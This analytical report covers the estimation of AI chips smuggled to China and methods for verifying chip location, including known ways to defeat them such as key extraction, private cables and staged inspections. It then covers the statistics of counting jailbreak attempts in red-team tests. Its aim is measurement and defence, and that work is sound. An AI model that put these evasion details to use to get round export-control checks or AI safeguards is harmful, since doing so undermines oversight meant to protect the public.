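Most of the case evidence consists of accusations. In the largest case, made public in March 2026, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the final user, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors allege that the buyer repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. They charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the manufacturer, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The manufacturer is Supermicro. Its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirms its links to the men and notes that it is not a defendant.

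Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea convicts him but not Liaw or Chang. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

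The quantity is less certain than the existence of the scheme. Prosecutors valued only one batch of diverted servers, at least $510 million worth, which they say went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is about a fifth of what the company bought. Epoch assumed that at least half went to China because prosecutors also allege in the indictment that most of the servers did. Counting only the $510 million would cut the Supermicro entry from 141,000 H100-equivalents to about 29,000.

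Singapore police arrested three men in early 2025 over servers containing Nvidia chips that went to Malaysia. CNAS reports that the case involves $390 million of servers and that the men are accused of misrepresenting the servers' final destination. A conviction would therefore show that they lied about where the servers were going, but not necessarily that the servers reached China. Epoch's list has two entries, worth $250 million and $140 million, that add up to the same amount, and counts them as about 15,600 H100s.

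Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including an Nvidia employee, over 74 servers worth nearly $40 million. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 600 chips. The US had charged 17 people in six investigations by late 2026, according to a government statement reported in BusinessToday's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In the same statement, the government confirmed that it was criminally investigating Megaspeed but announced no charges against the company.

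The evidence is firmer for one entry on Epoch's list, which makes up 0.6% of the list's computing power. A plea deal in the case of a company called Hao Global supports the belief that 1,776 H100s reached China.

### Nvidia's denial

For much of this period, Nvidia disputed that its chips were being smuggled. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." According to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times, he argued that Nvidia's newest systems weigh nearly two tonnes and are too large to move secretly. He also told members of Congress that no buyer would take the risk, because smugglers would lose access to Nvidia's parts and repairs.

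The argument from size is weak because it applies mainly to the largest systems, which fill a whole rack, while dealers also sell much smaller servers and single cards. Heavy equipment also isn't hard to move with freight services. One defendant in the Taiwanese case asked a colleague to have the driver bring a forklift. The loss of support is a better argument, since a server without repairs or software updates may not last as long. But this affects the value of a smuggled chip more than whether anybody smuggles it, and Chinese buyers were evidently willing to pay.

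The timing also counts against Huang's denial. Singapore's police had already arrested the three men, and the $510 million of servers in the Supermicro case allegedly went to China the same spring that Huang was reassuring Congress. He may not have known about those shipments, which came to light later.

Huang changed his position in December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told a Senate committee, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and had never knowingly diverted chips. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. Nvidia now plans to require buyers outside the United States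 to run software that reports where their servers are.

Nvidia and its critics now agree that smuggling happens, but they still disagree about how much Nvidia knew. Huang's admission doesn't help settle whether the total is nearer 290,000 or 1.6 million chips.

### Smuggled and unlocated chips

Smuggled chips and unlocated chips overlap only in part, which gives four combinations:

| | Location confirmed | Location not confirmed |
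|---|---|---|
| **Lawful** | An H100 that an inspector has just checked in a registered data centre | An H20 that Nvidia legally sold to a Chinese company and that no official has checked since |
| **Diverted** | An H100 that investigators have traced to a data centre in China | An H100 that left a Malaysian warehouse and disappeared |

The right-hand column is the total number of unlocated chips. Epoch and CNAS estimate only the part of the bottom row that was smuggled to China, which is most of it. CNAS itself mentions a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

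The Megaspeed case shows how easily unlocated chips can be counted as smuggled. Epoch cites press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of 50,000 is the same kind of figure as "material unaccounted for" in nuclear accounting. Public evidence doesn't show where those chips are. Smugglers may have taken all of them to China, but some could be in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch is right to allow for anything from none to all of them having been smuggled, although its list of cases counts all 50,000.

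Records can also list a smuggled chip as accounted for. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants set up thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse, and that Sun used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them before a government inspection. If the trick had worked, officials would have recorded servers as being in Southeast Asia when they were already in China.

Real chips can mislead inspectors too. CNAS describes a Chinese company that ordered about 2,400 H100s through a Malaysian shell company. Its broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house the chips in case Nvidia came to check, and the chips went to China some weeks later. An inspector who visited before then would have found them all, apparently in lawful use.

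Lawful chips could easily make up most of the unlocated total. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3% of the world's stock, the whole stock is about 22 million. If authorities could not confirm the location of 5% of the remaining chips, that would add more than a million H100-equivalents to the unlocated total, well above Epoch's central estimate for smuggling. The real share could be much higher, since most owners have never had to report where their chips are.

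Epoch's total also differs from the number of unlocated chips because it is cumulative. It includes every chip smuggled to China since the start of the period, so it can never fall, whereas the number of chips unlocated on a given date can fall. If an agency traced 100,000 smuggled chips next year, it would make progress on the indicator, but Epoch's total would stay the same.

Estimates built from known cases could rise when enforcement improves, even if smuggling stays flat or falls. Suppose smuggling stays the same but investigators begin to catch half of it instead of a quarter. The number of known cases would double, and an analyst who still assumed a 25% detection rate would report that smuggling had doubled too. To track a trend with these estimates, an analyst would need a new measurement of the detection rate each year, which nobody has.

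The estimates don't include serial numbers or current addresses either, so an inspector can't use them to identify which chips to look for. But they could be used to check an official count. Any chip that smugglers took to China should appear in that count as unlocated, as traced to an unauthorised holder, or as destroyed. If those groups totalled only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, compared with Epoch's minimum of 290,000, either Epoch's estimate would be much too high or the official register would be missing many chips.

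## Can a chip prove where it is?

An inspector's count can be out of date by the next morning. If officials could check a chip's location over the internet, they could do it every day and send inspectors only where a check failed. But anyone who has secretly moved a chip also controls its network connection.

Satellite navigation can't reliably prove where a chip is. The walls and metal racks of a data centre block much of the signal, which is also cheap to forge. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes an attack on GPS that cost researchers about $200. Locating a chip by its internet address or nearby wireless networks is no safer, since a researcher fooled one such system for less than $120. IAPS prefers to time how long a chip takes to answer a message. No signal can travel faster than light, so the response time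 limits how far away the chip can be.

### Timing a signed reply

The check uses a landmark, a server whose location inspectors already know. The landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside, and the landmark measures how long the exchange takes. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The signature also identifies the chip, which a serial number sticker can't do reliably. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case allegedly carried real serial numbers, but they would have had no key to sign with.

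The round-trip time sets a limit on the distance:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance between the landmark and the chip, v is the speed of the signal and t is the round-trip time. The division by two is there because the signal makes the journey twice. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km:

200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

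Radio and satellite links can be faster than fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, the same reply puts the chip within 1,500 km. Both distances are maximums, and the chip could be much closer.

Suppose a company has moved a chip to Shanghai and claims it is still in Singapore, about 3,800 km away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a message from a landmark in Singapore would take at least 25 milliseconds to reach Shanghai and return, so the company can't produce a reply within 10 milliseconds. It could put a computer in Singapore to receive the challenge, but the computer would still have to send the number to Shanghai and wait for the signature.

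The company can easily slow the reply down, but this only widens the area where the chip could be. A reply after 60 milliseconds would give a limit of 6,000 km at fibre speed, which includes both cities. A reply after 200 milliseconds would give 20,000 km, about half the Earth's circumference, so the chip could be anywhere on Earth even if it answered every challenge correctly.

All this depends on the key staying inside the chip. If the company extracted the key and copied it to a computer in Singapore, that computer could sign the challenge in time while the chip worked in Shanghai.

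El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which draws on an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, calls the method ping-based location verification and likens it to Apple's Find My service. The purpose is similar, but a phone usually works out its own position and reports it. With ping-based verification, the landmark does the timing, so the method doesn't rely on the device to report its location truthfully.

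### From a distance to a country

A single landmark can only place the chip within a circle on the map. With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap. But the circles are often much too large, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS gives the example of a message sent from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 km away, that passed through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and travelled 11,050 km. Even with no other delays, timing alone would put the sender up to 11,050 km from New York.

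A later design document, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors to show how a working system could deal with this. Each landmark would time the chip about 20 times and keep the shortest result, since congestion can only add delay. The landmarks would also time messages to one another. Because the landmarks' positions are known, these tests show how far a signal usually travels in a given time on that region's networks. The system would then use a distance limit that covers about 95% of the test results, which is tighter than the limit set by physics.

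Researchers have achieved an accuracy of about 100 km with 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. It may not be enough near a border. Gdansk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad are about 100 km apart, a difference of one millisecond in round-trip time through fibre. The design document suggests placing more landmarks near such borders or adding digitally signed satellite signals.

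The tighter limits are easier to cheat, however. Suppose tests show that ordinary traffic in a region covers at most 60 km per millisecond of round-trip time. The system would then place a chip that replies in 9 milliseconds within 540 km. But a smuggler with a direct private cable could get that reply from 900 km away, because light in fibre covers 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time. The claim that nobody can make a chip look nearer than it is is strictly true only when the system assumes the speed of light in a vacuum.

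Officials could use that speed for every check, but many honest owners would then fail because their chips' replies take roundabout routes, making the circles too large to rule out a forbidden country. After some experiments with real landmarks, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases. Officials therefore have to choose between a speed that a well-equipped attacker might beat and one that leaves many lawful chips unlocated.

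The tighter limit is probably good enough against most smugglers. A shell company that resells servers is unlikely to run a private cable across a border, and the cable might attract attention, though a government could afford one. IAPS expects timing to discourage most cheats, but warns that moderately or highly advanced attackers could still manipulate it.

A chip that is where it should be can also appear to be somewhere else. The design document recommends flagging a chip only after its results have been consistently suspicious for hours or days. That would prevent errors caused by brief network congestion, but it would help less with an unusual network route, which might last for months and affect every chip in a building.

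### Tests on real chips

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of the method on H100 chips, which can already sign a message to prove their identity. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two sources told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses something similar to track its own AI processors across its data centres and protect them against theft.

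These examples are good evidence that companies can build such a system, but weaker evidence that it would catch smugglers. Alphabet controls both the chips and the buildings, so it isn't checking on a hostile owner. The accuracy figures for Europe and the United States come from research on locating computers on the internet, not from trials on smuggled AI chips. A more useful trial would give a red team a few hundred chips in known places and let it try to make some appear to be elsewhere.

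Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that somebody with physical access to a chip might extract the stored key used to identify it. They propose recognising each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their method recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Tracking hundreds of thousands of chips would be much harder, because even a low error rate would misidentify many of them.

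### Nvidia's software

Nvidia already offers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can report where its chips are. It is free software for monitoring the condition and performance of chips across data centres, which Nvidia announced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. A program on the customer's servers collects readings and sends them to an Nvidia service. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which relays a report by The Register, these readings include network delay, and the software signs them using a certificate built into each chip.

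The tool was optional at first. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds, such as Megaspeed, are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. During audits, they would use the tool to show American officials where their chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips.

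The 100,000 chips are a small part of the world's stock, which is roughly 22 million H100-equivalents according to the Epoch figures in the previous section. Even if each chip were five times as powerful as an H100, together they would make up only about 2% of the total. The 100,000 figure comes from Nvidia, and Voltgrid News notes that nobody outside the company has checked it. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what will happen to a company that refuses.

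The strength of the location check is also unclear. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations in an audit. If trusted landmarks time the replies, the limits on distance described above apply. If the customer's own server measures and reports the delay, the customer might be able to change the figure before anyone signs it.

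Nvidia's software runs on its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. But Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* lists attestation, the signed proof of a chip's identity, only for the two newer generations. Since others have demonstrated location checks on the H100, this gap seems to lie in the software, and Nvidia might be able to close it with an update.

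Nvidia's statements about whether it can locate its chips have changed. According to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), former staff members told Semafor that Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that locating its chips would take entirely new technology and that the tracking would be easy to fool. But AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reported that May that Nvidia had acknowledged it could develop a system to send limited data, including location. After announcing Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in.

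Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, says Nvidia's representatives gave an even more confident answer in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that they had reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Foster added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. He supports a law that would require location checks, so he has a reason to stress the remark. But Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that Nvidia can't locate any of its chips, at least when the customer cooperates.

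### What a silent chip means

Timing can't locate a chip that doesn't reply. The chip may be in a warehouse, on a ship or broken. It may be running in a data centre that has no internet connection for security reasons, or behind a firewall that blocks the challenge. Smugglers may also have it. The lack of a reply doesn't show which of these is true, and a smuggled chip can still train a model without replying.

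The share of chips that a timing check can locate has a large effect on the count. If N is the number of chips on the register, f is the share that can sign a reply and r is the share of those that the check succeeds in locating, then:

chips not located = N × (1 − f × r)

Suppose a country has imported 100,000 high-end chips. Of these, 60,000 are recent models that can sign a reply and 40,000 are older models that can't. Smugglers have taken 1,000 of the recent chips and keep them offline. The table shows what officials would find at different rates of success.

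| Recent chips located | Recent chips not located | All chips not located | Smuggled share of recent chips not located |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30,000 | 70,000 | 3% |
| 80% | 12,000 | 52,000 | 8% |
| 95% | 3,000 | 43,000 | 33% |
| 98% | 1,200 | 41,200 | 83% |

The number of smuggled chips is the same in every row, yet the total that officials can't locate ranges from 41,200 to 70,000. A government that published only this total could report a large improvement after owners fixed their firewalls, even though it had recovered no smuggled chips. A network fault could also raise the total. Governments should therefore publish the share of chips that replied alongside any total.

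A high success rate is still very useful to investigators. At 50%, they would have to look into about 30 silent chips to find one that had been smuggled. At 98%, most silent chips would be smuggled.

The pattern of missing replies can also help investigators tell smuggling from breakdowns. Broken chips tend to stop responding a few at a time in many places, while smugglers often take a whole shipment. If 1,000 chips from a single buyer stopped responding on the same afternoon, officials would have good reason to visit. In the Malaysian case that CNAS described, a daily check would have shown that about 2,400 H100s stopped responding together when they left for China.

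Regular checks would also give an earlier warning than the draft treaty's 90-day updates. If 1,000 H100s disappeared, a daily check would leave officials more than a week to act before the chips could complete the banned training run. However, officials might need some or all of that time to find out whether the data centre had just lost its connection.

Owners could explain in advance why some chips won't reply to location checks. Under the design document, they would report when they resell a chip or take it out of service. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, suggests periodic on-site audits for data centres that stay offline. A chip would then count as unlocated only if it had neither replied nor passed an inspection recently.

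### Older chips

In the example, the 40,000 older chips make up most of the unlocated total in every row of the table. Better timing can't help locate them, so inspectors would have to check them in person or by video. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that owners could stage a video inspection or fake the pictures with AI. If inspectors verified all 40,000, the total in the last row would fall from 41,200 to 1,200.

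Manufacturers could add location verification to some older chips. James Petrie, a specialist in computing security at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia would only need to update the firmware, the basic software that runs on the chip, because the necessary hardware is already there. He didn't expect this to take much work. But someone has to install the update, and smugglers have no reason to, so it is unlikely to reveal the chips they have already taken to China.

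Older chips will make up less of the total as owners replace them, especially if officials count computing power. If each recent chip in the example has the computing power of 2.5 H100s and each older chip has that of one, the older chips are 40% of the stock but only 21% of its computing power. They would still be enough for a group to run a stolen model, so officials could not simply wait for them to wear out.

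### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to making some form of location check compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group including Foster introduced a matching bill in the House a few days later. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Cotton's version would require a security mechanism on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to report any credible evidence that somebody had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without permission.

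The bill defines the chips it covers by their export-control categories. PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high-end GPUs* notes that these include the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. The bill would therefore cover more than the data-centre processors in this indicator, and a count based on it would need to separate those processors from the other chips.

The bill does not require the timing method. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), exporters could also comply through inspections or sworn statements. This flexibility makes sense for offline data centres, but it could weaken the count. A sworn statement may deter an honest company from being careless and gives prosecutors grounds to charge one that lies, but it doesn't confirm where a chip is. If most exporters chose statements, they could all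 comply with the law even though officials had independently confirmed the location of very few chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, and the Senate later added it to its version of the annual defence bill. The measure would direct the Commerce Department to require that exported advanced chips have a way of tracking their location or monitoring the inventory. On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to keep the measure in the final package. His was the last approval it needed from congressional leaders, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. As of December 4, Congress had not passed the package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

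Even after the bill becomes law, it will take time to affect the number of unlocated chips. The Commerce Department will have to write the rules, and because the requirement applies before export, it won't cover chips that are already abroad or that stay in the United States.

### The dispute over backdoors

Nvidia's main public objection has been about security. In August 2025 it argued against kill switches, which disable a chip remotely, and backdoors, which give outsiders hidden access, because hackers as well as officials could use a permanent weakness in the hardware. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Nvidia also cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way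 to read protected messages.

This is a good argument against kill switches, but the bill doesn't require them. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a passage stating that nothing in the bill should be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. A timing check needs only a signature and a reply, and it gives the landmark no control over the chip or access to the customer's data.

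Nvidia still has some reason to fear that tracking chips will lead to disabling them remotely. Foster's original plan, as he described it in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, was to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He intends to propose a stricter law next year under which every advanced chip would need a licence to operate. This would address smugglers who keep chips offline to avoid tracking, since they lose nothing by doing so unless the chips then stop working. But it would create the remote control that Nvidia warned about, and a fault in the licensing system could shut down lawful data centres.

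Chinese regulators have objected to tracking as well. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American calls for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A buyer who distrusts the American government may not believe such a denial, whatever an American law prohibits. Nvidia has published the code of its Fleet Intelligence program for customers to inspect, but they would still have to trust the firmware and the chip itself.

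Customers who worry about privacy have more reason to object to Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, than to the simpler timing check that its critics proposed. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that a timing check would reveal only roughly where a chip is and nothing about what a customer does with it. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including power use, temperature and network activity, which could show when a customer's chips are busy.

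A later version of the bill mentions possible methods for verifying what work a chip is doing. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* also warns that, under this version, Chinese companies would advertise their chips as free of tracking and win customers from American firms. IAPS expects the opposite effect on trade, because a government that can check where chips go has less need to ban sales to whole countries. Neither prediction has been tested on buyers. Some might accept a location check in return for easier access to the best chips, while others might refuse on principle.

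Other critics doubt that the checks would stop a determined smuggler. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, acknowledges that checks based on software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips, and that tamper-proof designs would need much more research. The number of chips matters less if attackers find a cheap way to copy keys, because they could repeat it on each chip. Petrie told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's keys are on the chip and very hard to remove without specialised tools. A state could buy those tools, so officials should treat a reply from a high-risk buyer's chip as good evidence of its location but not proof.

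The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Researchers' cost estimates are low for an industry in which a single server can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars. IAPS estimated that setting up a basic timing system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million, and CSET found that timing was the cheapest way to comply with the bill, according to Infobae.

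Those estimates leave out much of the work that follows a failed check. In the example above, even a system that located 95% of recent chips would leave 3,000 for officials to trace, two-thirds of them lawful. AI Frontiers describes the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, as badly underfunded. Without more investigators, the bureau could have an accurate daily list of chips that haven't responded but too few people to look for them.

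## What does the number of jailbreak attempts measure?

Jailbreak attempts, unlike chips, have no natural unit. Suppose a tester opens ten conversations with a model, sends twenty messages in each, and gets the forbidden answer at the end of the last conversation. The tester has made ten attempts if each conversation counts as one, or 200 if each message does.

Automated tools widen the range of possible counts further. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attack methods on three small open-weight models. For each request, one method ran through 250 rounds of 512 candidate inputs, then produced a single answer for judging. This could be counted as one attempt, for the judged answer, or as 128,000, for all the candidate inputs.

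### The rules of the test

The organisers of a test also have to choose the requests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 160 requests that an earlier study had treated as harmful. Some were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules for only one of ten requests about political activities. A tester who gets answers on the first try to requests that the model is allowed to answer hasn't broken any safeguard. For this indicator, the requests should seek help that would be dangerous in practice, and the organisers should write down beforehand how complete an answer must be to count as a success.

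The measured success rate of a jailbreak can depend heavily on how the answers are judged. Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack method succeeded 96.0% of the time when a simple program counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 2.7% when an AI judge also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only restated the request.

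Even small judging errors matter when real successes are rare. If a judge wrongly counts one harmless answer in 1,000 as a successful jailbreak, a model that nobody can break will appear to break after about 1,000 tries, and a model that really breaks once in 1,000 tries will appear to break after about 500. Someone with the right expertise should therefore confirm every reported success before it is counted.

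A judge's errors can also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and a judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. The judge reports success rates of 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because its errors are mostly missed successes on the first and mostly failures counted as successes on the second.

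The count also depends on the tester's skill and tools. A biologist who has spent years attacking language models will probably need fewer tries than a novice, and a tester who knows how the company's filters work has a further advantage. Each count therefore applies to a particular kind of tester, and a report of the count should describe that tester's experience, inside knowledge and software.

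Finally, the organisers must decide whether the company may ban testers' accounts. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and, if it fails, a 1% chance of getting the account closed. A tester would break the model before losing the account only about 9% of the time. With bans switched off, the same tester would eventually succeed. Testing with bans covers the whole defence, while testing without them covers only the filters and the model's own refusals.

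### The average wait

The simplest model assumes that every try has the same chance of success, *p*, and that no try affects the next. The average number of tries up to and including the first success is then 1/*p*. If *p* is 0.1%, the average is 1,000. The chance of succeeding within *K* tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

Even if each try has only a 1% chance of success (*p*), an attacker has about a 60% chance of succeeding within 90 tries.

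A single test is a poor guide to the average number of tries, because individual tests can end far from it. At a *p* of 0.1%, half of all tests would succeed by the 693rd try. About one in twenty would succeed within 51 tries, and another one in twenty would take more than 2,990.

In the imaginary bulletin at the start of this report, a tester needed 400 attempts this year, up from 150. If each figure came from one test, that increase could easily be luck. Even if the safeguards had not changed, the second count would be at least 2.7 times the first in about 27% of cases. The increase would be convincing if each figure were an average over ten independent successes, but that would take about 1,500 attempts in the first year and 4,000 in the second.

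Developers and researchers seldom report this kind of uncertainty. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety tests and found that 79% relied on the proportion of passes and failures, typically without a margin of error. The paper recommends calling such a result an "observed frequency", because "probability" suggests that the result also holds outside the test.

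### When nobody succeeds

A test with no successes still sets an upper limit on *p*. If *p* were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. So after 3,000 failures, the testers can say with 95% confidence that *p* is no higher than about 0.1%. For any large number of tries *n*, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had yet to see a particular complication. The same arithmetic gives the 299 random checks that chip inspectors would need to rule out a 1% gap.

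A company with this result can claim that its model takes at least about 1,000 attempts to break on average, but not that it takes more than 3,000. The result is also weak evidence about more persistent attackers. If *p* were 0.1%, someone who made 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. To show with 95% confidence that such an attacker has less than a 5% chance of success, testers would need about 584,000 attempts without a success.

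Most tests are much smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a *p* of 0.1% would pass a widely used set of 520 harmful requests without a failure 59% of the time. Passing that set without a failure puts the upper limit on *p* at 0.57%, or one in 174. Each tenfold reduction in the limit takes ten times as many tries, so Kaur concludes that tests of this kind can't certify very low failure rates at a realistic cost. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces this problem to work published in 1993.

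The upper limit is also easy to misuse as an estimate. Suppose testers try to jailbreak one model 300 times and another 3,000 times, and no attempt succeeds. The upper limits are 1% and 0.1%, but the first is ten times higher because that model was tested less, not because it is more dangerous. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such a limit as a cautious estimate may backfire in later calculations.

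A result of 0% means little without the number of tries. No successes in 50 tries is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%, while no successes in 5,000 lowers that limit to about 0.06%. A single success in 5,000 may also appear as 0% after rounding. Even when companies report the number of tries, they may be counting different things. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), one OpenAI result covered repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 tries at each. In its report on its Gemini model, Google allowed between 5 and 30.

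### Tests that end early

Many tests run out of time or money before anyone succeeds. Suppose ten testers each have up to 500 tries. Four succeed, after 60, 140, 250 and 350 tries, and the other six use all 500 and fail.

If *p* is constant, the average number of tries needed is estimated by dividing all the tries by the number of successes. The successful testers made 800 tries and the others 3,000, so the estimate is 3,800 ÷ 4 = 950. With only four successes, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 370 to 3,500. Averaging only the four successful testers' tries gives 200, which is too low because it ignores the testers whom the safeguards stopped. Counting each failure as a success on the 500th try gives 380, which is still too low.

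Statisticians call the six unfinished tests right-censored, because any success would have come after the record ended. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) applied the methods used for such trials to jailbreaks in *Helpful to a Fault*. They gave an automated attacker up to ten plans for each of 176 harmful tasks, with up to ten turns of conversation per plan. They counted each whole plan as one attempt and censored any task still unfinished after the tenth plan.

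They then plotted the share of tasks on which the attacker had succeeded after one plan, two plans and so on. Their method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, uses only the tests still running at each step. If one of ten tests stops without a success after 50 tries and another succeeds on the 60th, that success counts as one in nine. The method works even if *p* changes.

Treating tests that stop early as unfinished assumes that they stopped for reasons unrelated to how close the tester was to success. A power cut would satisfy that assumption, but a ban might not, because the company may be most likely to ban the testers who are doing best. Treating banned testers' tests as unfinished could then make the model look harder to break than it is when bans are turned off. Organisers should therefore report bans separately.

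Talokar and colleagues also reduce each curve to one number by adding up the share of tasks on which the attacker has succeeded after each plan. Suppose an attacker eventually succeeds on 60% of tasks against each of two models. If every success against the first model comes with the first plan, its total is 6.0. If every success against the second comes with the tenth plan, its total is 0.6, which reflects the extra plans the attacker needed to reach the same success rate. This total is easier to compare than the average number of plans needed for a success, which has no finite value if some tasks never succeed.

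### Why real attempts are not independent

A tester's chance of success can rise as she learns. For example, she might have a 0.01% chance on each try until, after 500 failures, she discovers a weakness that raises it to 10%. She would then probably succeed within the next few dozen tries. Just before the discovery, the 3/*n* rule would have put the upper limit on *p* at 0.6%. That limit, though correct for the tries she had already made, would be far too low after the discovery.

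Kaur therefore argues that a hundred tries by an expert who learns from each one amount to a single trial, which Kaur calls a campaign. Repeating the trial requires a different tester who knows nothing about the first one's results. On this view, 3,000 failed tries by one expert count as one failed campaign, so they don't justify the 0.1% limit.

A failed campaign can be strong evidence that a model is well protected if the testers usually break weak safeguards and rarely break strong ones. In an example from Kaur, a team breaks poorly protected models in 90% of campaigns and well-protected ones in 10%, so a failure is nine times as likely against a well-protected model. If the team instead breaks well-protected models 85% of the time, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely and is much weaker evidence. Kaur suggests checking a team's skill by first testing it on a model that is known to be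 breakable. Few developers publish the result of such a check, and without one, nobody can tell whether a campaign failed because the safeguards were strong or because the testers were weak.

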